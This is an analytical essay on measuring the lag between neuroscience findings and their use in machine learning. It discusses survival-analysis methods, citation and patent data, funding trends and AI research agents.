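The best protection is to choose the findings before checking what became of them. Ioannidis's team chose the 101 medical papers this way, as he explains in *Materializing research promises*. They screened five years of six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, and kept every article that clearly promised a major clinical application, whether or not it later succeeded.

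A similar study of neuroscience could compare, say, the papers of 1979–1983 with those of 2012–2016. It would need a different criterion, because neuroscientists have more reason to mention AI today than they did in 1980. It might be fairer to include every paper that reports or proposes a mechanism by which the brain learns, remembers or processes its input. Two people could separately apply this rule to the abstracts, without looking up later use, and only then search for algorithms that drew on each finding.

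Findings that engineers have not used must stay on the list as right-censored entries, meaning that the lag is at least the finding's present age. For example, in 1997 Henry Markram and colleagues reported spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. Engineers have built networks that learn by this rule, so it has reached first use. But no such network is known to have matched the best alternatives on an accepted test, so the entry for competitive use is "more than 29 years".

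Ending the observation period slightly before the present also helps. Seaman and colleagues left out deaths from the last four days of their records because about a fifth of deaths took longer than that to be reported. Similarly, an algorithm published in 2026 may draw on a brain finding before anyone who studies transfers has noticed the connection. Ending the count in 2024 would avoid marking such findings as unused.

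### Estimating the lag while some findings are still waiting

Leaving out the censored findings would reintroduce the truncation, and counting their present ages as completed lags would understate the true lags. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) solved this problem with a method that uses each case for as long as it was observed.

Their example has two groups, like an older and a newer cohort of findings. Researchers begin testing 100 items at the start of 1955, and 70 fail in the first year and 15 more in the second. They add 1,000 new items at the start of 1956, and 750 of these fail during that year. At the end of 1956, the researchers want to estimate the share of items that will last two years.

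The newer group has been on test for only one year, but it still helps to estimate the share of items that last one year. Across both groups, 280 of 1,100 items did so, or 25.5%. Of the 30 older items that began a second year, 15 lasted to the end of it, or 50%. The estimated share that lasts two years is the product of these, 12.7%. Dropping the 250 newer items that were still working would have given 15 out of 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd.

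For brain findings, a "failure" on this test would be an adoption. The general formula for the share still unused after t years is

S(t) = Π (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

The product runs over every lag tⱼ ≤ t at which a finding was adopted. Here dⱼ is the number of findings adopted at lag tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number still unused and under observation just before that lag.

The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to a case's prospects. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, give the example of patients who leave a drug trial because of side effects, which breaks this assumption. Brain findings are less likely to break it, because they are censored only by the present date, which has nothing to do with a finding's merit. However, nearly all the heavily censored findings are recent, so each era needs its own curve. Otherwise, the older findings will determine the estimate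 for the newer ones at long lags.

The curve may also never reach a median, the lag by which half the findings are in use. Only 27 of the 101 medical technologies had reached a randomised trial after two decades. For such data, Kaplan and Meier advise reporting the share remaining at the last observed time and not guessing beyond it. That advice suits a field in which engineers may never use most findings.

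Analysts often use the logrank test to compare two curves. At each lag, it calculates how many adoptions to expect in each era if both had the same rate, then compares the totals with the actual numbers. Clark and colleagues apply it to a lung cancer trial in which 54 patients relapsed after radiotherapy plus chemotherapy, against 70.6 expected, and 70 relapsed after radiotherapy alone, against 53.4 expected. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.3% of the time. But the trial had 124 relapses, more than nine times the number of known transfers.

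### Counting backwards from adoption

Compiling a candidate list takes a lot of work, and so far only lists of completed transfers exist. AIDS researchers in the 1980s had the same difficulty. Doctors could date infections caused by blood transfusions, but usually only after the patient had developed AIDS. Nobody knew how many others were infected and still well. *Semiparametric tail-index estimation for randomly right-truncated heavy-tailed data* (2021) reanalyses a well-known set of these records, which covers 258 adults who had developed AIDS by 30 June 1986.

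In 1988 Stephen Lagakos and colleagues analysed these records by reversing time, an idea with older roots in astronomy. For each lag j, the method takes the cases that have a lag of j or less and began at least j years ago, so that a lag of j would have been visible in all of them. It then finds the share gⱼ whose lag is exactly j. The estimated share of lags no longer than t is

F(t) = Π (1 − gⱼ)

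where the product runs over all the observed lags longer than t.

Among the thirteen transfers, the longest lag is HippoRAG's 38 years. Only seven of the findings, including HippoRAG's, are at least 38 years old, so g is 1/7 and an estimated 86% of lags are shorter than 38 years. The raw list gives 92% because it includes findings too young to have such a long lag. The next longest lag is about 30 years, for independent component analysis. Seven findings again qualify, so the estimated share of lags below 30 years is 6/7 × 6/7, or 73%. Repeating this down to the shortest lag gives a median of 17 years, compared with 13 in the raw list.

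That is a better estimate of the typical lag to first use, but the method can't correct for survivorship. Seaman and colleagues point out that such data contain no information about cases that take longer than the whole observation period. If engineers used only one brain finding in a thousand, the calculation would still give 17 years.

If a fitted curve is used to fill the gap, the estimate depends on the choice of curve, because curves that agree closely over the observed range can diverge beyond it. In the COVID-19 data, the estimated share of patients who survived more than 30 days, among those who eventually died, ranged from 21% to 88% depending on the model and assumptions. Seaman and colleagues also warn that a minority of cases may take far longer than the rest, such as patients kept alive on ventilators. Hippocampal indexing, unused for 38 years, may be such a case.

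AIDS research also suggests how long such estimates can take to settle. *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion* (Medley, Anderson and Cox, 1987) reported that earlier work had put the average time from infection to AIDS at 4.5 years in one analysis and 15 in another. It estimated 8.2 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59. *A model-based estimate of the mean incubation period for AIDS* (Lui, Darrow and Rutherford, 1988) estimated 7.8 years from a group of 84 homosexual and bisexual men whose year of infection was known from blood tests. The agreement between two different kinds of data supported the figure better than either analysis alone. Similarly, an estimate of the lag based on known transfers would be more convincing if a candidate list gave a similar answer.

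A rougher check on the known transfers compares only lags short enough to have been observed in both groups. Among findings at least twelve years old, two from before 2000 reached an algorithm within twelve years, after 3 and 9 years, and three from after 2000 did, after 4, 8 and 11 years. The mean lag is slightly longer for the recent group, at 7.7 years compared with 6, but five cases are too few for the difference to be meaningful.

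### The share adopted within ten years

With a candidate list, the simplest fair comparison is the share of each cohort that engineers adopted within a fixed period, such as ten years. Findings must be at least ten years old to be included, so those published after 2016 can't be counted yet. In the constant-lag example, the share is 25% for both the 1980 and 2010 findings, which correctly shows no change.

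Kaplan and Meier call this approach the reduced-sample estimate. In their example, 15 of the 100 older items lasted two years, so the estimate is 15% instead of 12.7%. This approach discards information from the newer group but does not require the assumption that the two groups are alike. That is an advantage when comparing eras, because the comparison is meant to test whether they are alike.

A ten-year window may be too short, however. In the medical cohort, technologies with no published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to have one later, so a window of about that length would capture most first human studies. In machine learning, only five of the thirteen known transfers had lags of ten years or less. A 20-year window would capture ten of the thirteen, but no finding from the deep-learning era will be old enough for it until 2032.

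The share of new findings that reach machine learning within a decade can also rise for two reasons. Engineers may use the same findings sooner, or they may use more findings at the same speed. Only the first is a shorter lag. Comparing the shares at five, ten and fifteen years would help to separate the two, because a general speed-up should raise the five-year share proportionally the most.

In the medical cohort, technologies moved to clinical testing about eight times faster if the paper had an author who worked in industry, with a plausible range of three to nineteen times. If industry laboratories wrote more of the recent neuroscience papers, the share adopted within ten years might rise without any improvement in the adoption of university papers.

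### What a handful of cases can show

Suppose there are three transfers from each era, and all three recent lags are shorter than all three early ones. This is the clearest possible result with six cases. A permutation test calculates how often it would arise if the era made no difference. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six lags to label as recent, and only one gives this result, so the p-value is 1/20, or 5%, which barely meets the usual standard. The p-value is 10% if the researcher would also have reported a change in the opposite direction.

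A similar test, based on the ranks of the lags, gives a p-value of about 40% for the thirteen transfers grouped by date of first use. This means that assigning the transfers to the groups at random would produce a difference at least this favourable to a speed-up about 40% of the time.

Grouping the same transfers by the date of the finding gives a p-value of about 2%, which many researchers would call significant. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the shorter recent lags, but truncation distorts this comparison and is enough to explain them.

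The lags to default use are unsuitable even for a test like this, because the three known ones all end in 2012 and are not independent.

The number of cases needed depends on how much lags vary. Lags are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where halving a lag always has the same size, ln 2 or about 0.69. If the logarithms have standard deviation σ, the number of transfers needed in each era is roughly

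n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln 2)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real halving of the lag. With σ = 1, a study would need about 33 transfers per era. That value is reasonable, since σ is about 0.9 for the thirteen known transfers and the spread in the 2008 medical study implies about 0.85. Even σ = 0.85 would require 24 per era. With the five early and eight later transfers now known, the lag would have to change about fivefold for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

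A candidate list would need far more than 33 findings, because most of them would have no completed lag. If 27% of them reached an algorithm, as 27% of the medical technologies reached a trial, 33 completed lags per era would require about 120 findings in each. The recent era would need more, because some of its findings that will reach an algorithm have not done so yet.

The ten-year test needs large numbers as well. If engineers adopted 2 of 10 early findings within ten years and 3 of 10 recent ones, the difference would not show that adoption had sped up, because a result at least this favourable to the recent era would occur half the time with no real change. The recent count would have to reach 7 of 10 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. To detect a true rise from 20% to 30% with the same 80% chance, a study would need nearly 300 findings per era.

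A halving of the lag would be easier to detect if engineers eventually used every finding. In the constant-lag example, the share used within ten years would then rise from 25% to 50%, and 58 findings per era would be enough. If engineers eventually used only a quarter of findings, the share would rise from about 6% to about 12.5%, and the study would need around 340 per era. The medical researchers found 101 suitable papers in five years of six journals, so finding 340 would probably mean screening more journals or a longer period. The period can't yet be longer for the deep-learning era, because only findings from 2012 to 2016 have had ten years to be used.

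## What larger records of citations, patents and adoption show

Databases of scientific papers record which paper cites which, and the largest hold billions of these links. They could replace the thirteen known transfers with thousands of connections between machine learning and neuroscience. A researcher would take the machine learning papers from each year, pick out their references to neuroscience, and calculate two quantities:

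share = references to neuroscience / all references

age = year of the citing paper − year of the cited paper

The share of references in machine learning papers that go to neuroscience roughly measures how much machine learning draws on brain research. If the lag had shrunk, the average age of those neuroscience references should have fallen. Nobody appears to have published both figures for machine learning. Existing studies cover the use of AI within neuroscience, AI's references to neighbouring fields such as psychology, or the age of all AI references together.

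### AI inside neuroscience

*Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) covers about 856,000 papers from 421 neuroscience journals, published between 1970 and 2019. Only 3% had an AI keyword in the title or abstract. The yearly share began to rise in the late 1980s, levelled off around 1995, and then climbed quickly from 2007 onward, reaching about 10%. Papers with AI keywords relied much more on computer science, physics and statistics than other neuroscience papers did, and their authors became increasingly isolated from other neuroscientists.

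This record mainly shows AI methods entering neuroscience. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, sorted almost the same papers into nine clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Since the 1990s, AI has grown most closely alongside research on neurodegenerative diseases, and methods from one cluster have rarely spread to the others. A count of all papers combining AI with neuroscience would therefore include many about programs that help diagnose disease. Growth in such papers is not evidence that findings about the brain reach machine learning sooner.

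The data would also be hard to reuse to study the opposite direction. They leave out conference proceedings, where machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work, including the 2012 ImageNet network and the transformer. They also count the journal *Neurocomputing* as neuroscience, although one of the two databases behind the list classifies it only as computer science. An engineer who cited a training method from that journal would seem to be citing brain research.

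To find out which disciplines used the papers, Fontaine and colleagues counted only citations from the first year or so after publication. This avoided one form of truncation, because papers from 1970 had no more time to collect citations than papers from 2019. A study of transfers would need a much longer window.

### What AI papers cite

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tracks the references in AI papers from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. A summary on one author's website, *evolution of AI*, also mentions a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". A blogger who read the study's chart, in *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology [empirical evidence]* (2024), concluded that references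 to psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and declined until 1990. The post's title exaggerates, because it describes a lower share as a complete stop. But if the blogger's reading is right, AI researchers had turned away from psychology long before the deep-learning era.

*Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) cites the same study to suggest that neuroscience is no longer the predominant guide for AI. That is plausible, but the decline in references to psychology is only indirect evidence. Many psychologists study behaviour without observing the brain, so AI researchers could cite less psychology while citing as much neuroscience as before.

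In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) traced 3.1 million references from about 77,000 papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Computer science received 82% of them, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Psychology's share of the references outside computer science also grew, but Wahle and colleagues think this is probably because applications increasingly use psychological models of emotion, behaviour and well-being, and few of those references would point to a finding about the brain.

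Their 23 categories do not include neuroscience, so a paper on the hippocampus might count as biology, medicine or psychology. Adding one would not be enough, because the program that assigns fields is right only 86% of the time. If its errors fell evenly on the other 22 fields, each would wrongly receive about 0.6% of all references. The true share for neuroscience could easily be that small, and errors would then make up much of the measured figure.

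A broader study seems to find the opposite. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and concluded that AI had come to rely more on outside disciplines. They included computer vision, machine learning and web search as well as language, which may explain the difference. The increase could come from references to medicine or engineering rather than neuroscience. Neither study supports the claim that machine learning now draws on neuroscience more than it used to.

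### Why younger references need not mean faster transfer

AI papers cited much more recent work in 2022 than in 2013. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) analysed about 300,000 preprints and found that the average age of references fell over that period from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning and from 10.9 to 6.2 years in language processing. The average decrease was 43% across four AI fields but only 4% across four other areas of computer science. In seven categories outside computer science, the average age rose slightly.

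The average age of references can fall because more papers are being published, even if AI researchers absorb new findings no faster than before. The number of AI preprints in the data grew from about 3,000 in 2013 to nearly 38,000 in 2022, or 32% a year. Suppose researchers are always equally likely to cite any paper from the past 40 years. If the number of papers published each year is constant, their references will be 20 years old on average. After nine years of growth at 32%, the average will be about 12 years, a fall of almost 40%, because far more of the papers available to cite are recent.

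This example probably exaggerates the effect, because some of the growth came from researchers who used to publish without posting preprints. Still, it supports Nguyen and Eger's view that younger references are a by-product of a fast-moving field.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Citation Amnesia*, which studied 20 broad fields, along with language processing and machine learning, from 1980 to 2023. They found that many fields had recently begun to cite old work less, even after an adjustment for the number of papers. But the adjustment doesn't rule out growth in the number of papers as the cause. It divides the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers published that year. If a field grew from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year and the average age of its references stayed the same, the adjusted age would still fall by 25%.

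A change in the mix of references can also lower their average age. Wahle and colleagues found that the computer science papers language researchers cite are mostly 4 to 10 years old, while the papers they cite from other fields are more often 10 to 20 years old. If the averages were 7 and 15 years and never changed, the rise in computer science's share of references from 54% to 83% would lower the overall average from 10.7 to 8.4 years, even though the work cited from other fields would be no newer.

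Funding may also affect the age of cited work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are more insular and favour recent work more. If these companies fund a growing share of AI papers, the average age of references will fall even if no researcher's reading habits change.

References can also become older for reasons unrelated to transfer. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) found that the median age of references in language processing rose steadily from 1990 to 2014, then began to fall. A young field has few old papers of its own to cite, so its references naturally get somewhat older as it matures. Online archives also made old papers easier to find.

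Most of these problems are smaller if the references to neuroscience are kept separate. What matters then is the growth of neuroscience, which has been much slower than that of AI. A researcher can correct for it by calculating, for each age *a*,

citation rate(*a*) = machine learning references to neuroscience papers of age *a* / number of neuroscience papers published *a* years earlier

If machine learning researchers had become quicker to use brain research, the rate for papers under ten years old should have risen relative to the rate for older papers. The databases contain most of the information needed to calculate this, but someone would first have to identify the neuroscience papers reliably.

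### References without transfers, and transfers without references

Researchers often cite work that had little effect on what they did. An engineer may mention the brain in an introduction to make a method sound more natural, or to acknowledge a resemblance that someone noticed after the method was developed. For example, the biological references in DeepMind's 2015 Atari paper would make experience replay look like a transfer from neuroscience to machine learning, although the idea went in the other direction.

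*The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, 2025) examined 1,006 papers on large language models and the 2,544 psychology publications they cite, and identified common ways in which AI researchers misapply psychological theories. Researchers can misapply a theory and still be influenced by it, but these errors are a reason to read a sample of the papers before treating their references as evidence of transfer.

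Méndez Isla, Mauro and Kozlowski (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research*, tested how well references identify work that genuinely combines neuroscience and computer science. They searched journal papers from 1991 to 2023 using two keyword searches and two citation searches. One citation search selected papers with at least 15% of their references in the other field. The researchers then read the titles and abstracts of 522 randomly chosen papers from each search. The keyword searches returned fewer irrelevant papers and found more of the relevant ones.

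The test somewhat favoured keywords, because a paper counted as relevant only if its title or abstract made the combination clear. A paper that explained what it drew from neuroscience only in the main text would not have counted. The relevant papers also included work by neuroscientists using machine learning tools, so a study of transfers would have to separate the two directions by hand. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on references alone.

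A program can filter out some ornamental references. The one Nguyen and Eger used rates a reference as influential largely by how often the citing paper mentions it and in what context. Influential references were on average 0.8 years newer than references in general. Averages based on all references may therefore slightly overstate the age of the work that mattered most, but the difference is far too small to explain lags of decades.

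Citations can also understate use, and this error is harder to correct. Once an idea is familiar, researchers cite a textbook, a recent improvement, or nothing. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Le Cun and colleagues did not cite Hubel and Wiesel even in 1989, and people who use convolutional networks today have even less reason to cite recordings from cats. A method in default use may thus produce fewer references to its biological source than one that nobody adopted. Citation records are therefore better suited to dating first use than either of the later stages.

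To measure the lag to first use, a researcher could record, for every neuroscience paper from a given period, how many years passed before a machine learning paper cited it. Papers with no such citation would stay in the data as unfinished cases. This would supply the large candidate list that the thirteen transfers lack, and readers could check a sample of the citations to estimate how many reflect real influence.

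The growth of AI would still affect the result. Suppose each AI paper has a 1 in 10,000 chance of citing a particular finding. With 3,000 papers a year, the average wait for the first citation is more than three years. With 38,000, it is about three months, only because there are more papers. Counting the AI papers published before the first citation, as well as the years, would separate the effect of a larger field from that of researchers paying more attention to neuroscience.

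### Lags in industry, medicine and the spread of technology

Patents offer another large record, because inventors and examiners cite scientific papers in them. Francis Narin and colleagues reported in 1997 that references from US patents to papers by US researchers had roughly tripled in six years, from 17,000 in 1987–88 to 50,000 in 1993–94. This suggests a closer link between science and industry, but it doesn't show whether research was reaching patents faster. The ages of the cited papers can be distorted in the same ways as the ages of references in AI papers.

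The economist Edwin Mansfield measured the delay more directly by asking large US companies about new products and processes that had depended on recent academic research. The average time from the research to the market was about seven years for innovations introduced in 1975–85 and about six for those introduced in 1986–94. Mansfield defined recent research as work from the previous 15 years, so longer lags could not appear in either survey. For example, Hubel and Wiesel's finding would have been too old to count when Le Cun and colleagues published their digit reader. The one-year fall is therefore weak evidence of a general speed-up.

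People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren popularised the figure in 2000 after adding together estimates for successive steps, such as publication, inclusion in reviews and textbooks, and adoption by doctors. Their full claim was that it takes 17 years for 14% of original research to benefit patients, but the popular version drops the 14% and so ignores the research that never does. Morris and colleagues pointed out that other studies reached the same number by measuring different parts of the process, so the studies' agreement is largely a coincidence.

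A more recent estimate is slightly lower. In 2021 Sharon Khan, David Chambers and Gila Neta followed five practices in cancer control, including mammography and vaccination against the human papillomavirus. The practices took 13 to 21 years, and 15 on average, to go from a landmark publication to being received or used by half of the relevant people. The two-year difference isn't evidence that medicine has become faster, because the study included only five practices, all of which succeeded, and used different endpoints from the older estimate.

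The best evidence of a shorter lag comes from the spread of technology between countries. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 166 countries had taken to adopt 15 technologies from the past two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. The data leave out adoptions after the early 2000s, which could explain part of this speedup but probably not all of it, because almost every country had at least some mobile phones and internet access by then.

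This finding applies only to the last stage of the route from brain research to machine learning, when practitioners add a proven method to their networks. A country that adopts the telephone is likewise taking up a finished invention. Comin and Hobijn's data include nothing like the earlier stage of turning a finding about the brain into an algorithm.

Even a finished invention can arrive early without becoming widely used. In 2018 Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Brain-inspired methods since 2000 may have followed a similar pattern, in that some were first used quickly but none became a default choice.

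## Testing the reasons why the lag might have shrunk

A machine learning researcher in 2026 can read a neuroscience paper on the day its authors post it online, download the data behind it and test an idea from it within a week. Fukushima could do none of this in the 1970s. Changes like these could have shortened the lag, but each affects only part of it. The lag to first use has two parts:

lag = time until somebody takes up the finding + time to turn it into a working algorithm

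In the known cases, the wait before work on a paper starts is usually much longer than the work itself. McCulloch thought about all-or-none firing for thirteen years before he met Pitts, and the two then finished their paper within a year. HippoRAG appeared 38 years after the theory it uses, and the work on it took only a small part of that time. Faster programming and testing can therefore shorten the lag only a little, but it could shrink by decades if findings were noticed sooner.

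### A larger field

The number of AI preprints in Nguyen and Eger's data grew almost thirteenfold between 2013 and 2022. With more researchers at work, somebody should try each finding sooner. Suppose that N machine learning papers appear each year, that a share s of them try out a finding about the brain, and that their authors choose at random among F findings. The average wait for any one finding is then

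wait = F / (N × s)

Suppose there are 300 findings, and 1% of papers each try one. At the 2013 rate of 3,000 papers a year, the wait for a finding to be tried is ten years. At the 2022 rate of 38,000, it is about nine months.

The lag has not shrunk as much as the growth in machine learning research would suggest. The six methods first used since 2013 have a median lag of 9.5 years. Either the number of available findings has grown a great deal, or a smaller share of papers now draws on the brain, or researchers don't choose findings at random. The last is very likely, because six of the thirteen known transfers came from research on the visual system and the area around the hippocampus. If additional researchers keep returning to the same famous findings, they don't shorten the lag for obscure ones.

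Growth also makes it harder for an idea to spread beyond its first use. In 2012 researchers submitted 1,467 papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and in 2025 they submitted more than 21,000. The organisers accepted about a quarter in both years, so an accepted paper now competes for readers with more than 5,000 others instead of a few hundred. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans studied the effect of such growth across 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published about 100,000. Readers who can't keep up seem to turn to work that is already well known.

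A larger field therefore probably shortens the lag to first use and may lengthen the lag to default use. Response normalisation fits this pattern, because so many people were improving image networks after 2012 that they dropped it within three years.

### Preprints

In 1991 physicists began sharing papers on arXiv before journal review, and machine learning researchers later made it their main outlet. Biologists got a similar server, bioRxiv, in late 2013, and neuroscience became its largest category. In 2019 Richard Abdill and Ran Blekhman found that half of the bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals appeared there within 166 days, so someone who reads preprints typically learns of a finding about five and a half months sooner than someone who waits for the journal version.

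That is about 4% of the twelve-year median lag for the later transfers, but it matters more for the shortest lags. A wiring diagram of the larval fly's brain appeared as a preprint a little over three months before the journal version, and the first network built on it followed about two years later.

The time preprints save may not shorten the measured lag. If neuroscientists post their finding six months early and engineers post their algorithm six months early, the lag stays the same. If only the neuroscientists post early, and the lag is measured from the preprint, it gets longer even though engineers use the finding at the same time as before. Preprints can shorten the measured lag only if they help someone notice a finding they would otherwise have missed for years. Free access might do that for an engineer without a journal subscription, but the finding may be hard to notice among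 the tens of thousands of other papers on the same servers.

### Shared data, code and benchmarks

The statistician David Donoho has argued that machine learning advances quickly because its researchers share their data, share code that anyone can run, and compete on tasks with an agreed score. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher with a new component can put it into somebody else's working system, run the standard test and know almost at once whether the score went up.

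The Hierarchical Reasoning Model shows how fast testing can be. Wang and colleagues released it with its code in June 2025. By mid-August, ARC Prize had tested how much the model's brain-inspired modules contributed, and in October Jolicoeur-Martineau published a simpler model that did better. In contrast, it took nine years for a descendant of the neocognitron to match the state of the art on real digits. Open code has clearly shortened the time from an idea's first use to a verdict on it. In this case, though, the test results counted against the brain-inspired part, so faster testing did not produce a faster transfer. If most brain-inspired ideas fail, faster testing will mainly mean that they are rejected sooner.

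Benchmarks may also lead researchers to drop ideas too early. A new component has to beat methods that thousands of people have tuned for years, on hardware designed with those methods in mind. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this problem the "hardware lottery" in 2020. A year earlier, Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google had described how it affected capsule networks, an idea of Hinton's that he related to small columns of neurons in the cortex. Capsule networks needed operations for which the usual software had no fast version, so experiments on them ran slowly and used a lot of memory. This made it hard to find out how well they would work at the scale at which convolutional networks were winning.

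Accepted tests also leave out much of what animals do well. Zador and colleagues proposed in 2022 to fill this gap with an "embodied Turing test", which would compare each artificial animal with its living counterpart. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Engineers would start with the abilities of worms and flies and work up to those of rodents and primates, mostly using simulated animals. A finding about how the spinal cord controls a limb might visibly improve results on such a test, though not on a test of recognising photographs.

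However, simulated bodies take a lot of computing. The white paper said that training a single network to control one body could take days on specialised hardware, and it called for a shared computing platform on the model of a particle accelerator or a large telescope. Donoho's three habits are so effective because they rely on tests that take little time and computing, and tests on simulated bodies would take much more of both.

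### Money for NeuroAI

Funding could shorten the first and longest part of the lag by paying for people who read both literatures, since such people carried many of the ideas in the early cases. Zador and colleagues listed training a new generation of them as the first need, followed by the shared platform and basic research on how neural circuits compute. They complained that NeurIPS, which once presented computational neuroscience and machine learning side by side, now deals almost exclusively with machine learning, and that most engineers don't know what the field owes to neuroscience. If they are right, engineers have partly lost the way they used to learn about neuroscience findings, and new funding would first have to make up for that.

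Nobody appears to have added up what governments, foundations and companies spend on NeuroAI. Dedicated programmes are modest. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation gave $20 million over five years to an institute for artificial and natural intelligence led from Columbia University. In 2021, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic company, pledged up to $500 million over fifteen years to Harvard's Kempner Institute, or at most about $33 million a year. AI companies seldom publish separate figures for their NeuroAI work.

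Public funding for neuroscience is much larger, but it has been falling. The budget of the BRAIN Initiative, the US programme that paid for many of the new tools for recording and mapping neurons, fell by more than half in two years, from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. Its call of 31 August 2026 offered around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators and gave them 38 days to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The Transmitter's *Amid funding uncertainty, neuroscientists report a mix of cynicism, persistence* (2026) describes delayed and cancelled grants at other US agencies. The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) reports that in late August the National Science Foundation had still not issued new calls from the directorate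 that covers cognitive science, or replaced the programme officers who had left it.

In July 2026, the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in the scientific research it backs, while overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). This money is for using AI in research, whereas the lag concerns the use of neuroscience in machine learning. It could help neuroscientists analyse their data without bringing any of their findings to engineers.

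Even generous funding would take years to have an effect. A student who started a doctorate in both fields when the white paper appeared in 2022 would be finishing about now, so funding for training can't explain any of the thirteen known transfers. Grants for neuroscience alone would produce more new findings, which would make the lag seem to shrink, while the cuts since 2023 could make it seem to grow in the 2030s.

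Company programmes may do more per dollar to shorten the lag, since discoveries with industry authors progressed faster in the medical cohort. DeepMind, which employed neuroscientists alongside engineers, produced elastic weight consolidation eight years after the neuroscience discovery it drew on, and the grid-cell agent thirteen years after. The first lag is shorter than the median for the later cases and the second is slightly longer, so these two cases don't reproduce the medical result.

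### AI systems that do research

Programs built on language models can now search the literature, write code, run experiments and revise their ideas with little supervision. They improved very quickly. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) cites a 2025 test in which such agents completed a whole AI experiment less than 1% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on newer models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. In the original version of this test, that length doubled every four months, and in the new version some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue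 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In the same evaluation, the models did badly on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. This is probably because developers train models with automatic checks, which work well for code and mathematics but poorly for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm.

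The lag includes both kinds of work. Once somebody has written down a learning rule, an agent can program and test it, and the result of each step can be checked. Deciding which of a synapse's hundreds of types of molecule matter for learning takes judgement, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the decision was right. Suppose programming and testing take up two years of a twelve-year lag. An agent that did this work ten times faster would reduce the lag to 10.2 years, and an infinitely fast one would reduce it to 10.

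McCulloch's case is more hopeful, because a neuroscientist who has an idea but lacks the mathematics, as he did, could now ask a language model the same evening. Theorists already do something like this, according to The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought*. They used to avoid complex models because of the engineering involved. Now they can sketch a new learning rule or a modified recurrent network and have an agent build it, try it on synthetic data and refine it. Many of the ideas fail, which the article describes as an advantage. Some of these rules may prove useful in machine learning, although the theorists are trying to explain the brain.

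#### What agents have built so far

The clearest demonstrations in machine learning come from linear attention, a family of alternatives to the transformer's attention that need less computation. Ordinary attention keeps a record of every earlier word, which grows with the text, while linear attention uses a memory of fixed size. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) let a system of agents propose, test and analyse such designs in a loop. The system ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs that Xu and colleagues rate as state of the art. The best one improved on DeltaNet, an earlier design, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, a well-known human design, did.

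At that volume, testing is hardly an obstacle any more. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) lists the open choices in linear attention as what the memory keeps, how the network updates it and how the network retrieves what it needs. Neuroscientists have asked the same questions about the hippocampus for decades, so a finding about the brain could easily supply a candidate design. But the agents were searching for whatever scored best, and such a search can succeed without drawing on neuroscience.

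Agents can also produce a competitive algorithm outside machine learning. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had an agent look for motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The agent wrote an algorithm from scratch that separated real binding sites from shuffled sequences better than the standard program STREME across 132 proteins. It averaged 0.842 to STREME's 0.803, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ran eleven times faster. Smith had expected the steps of the scientific method to explain the success, but concluded that agents do not reason beyond what they learned in training.

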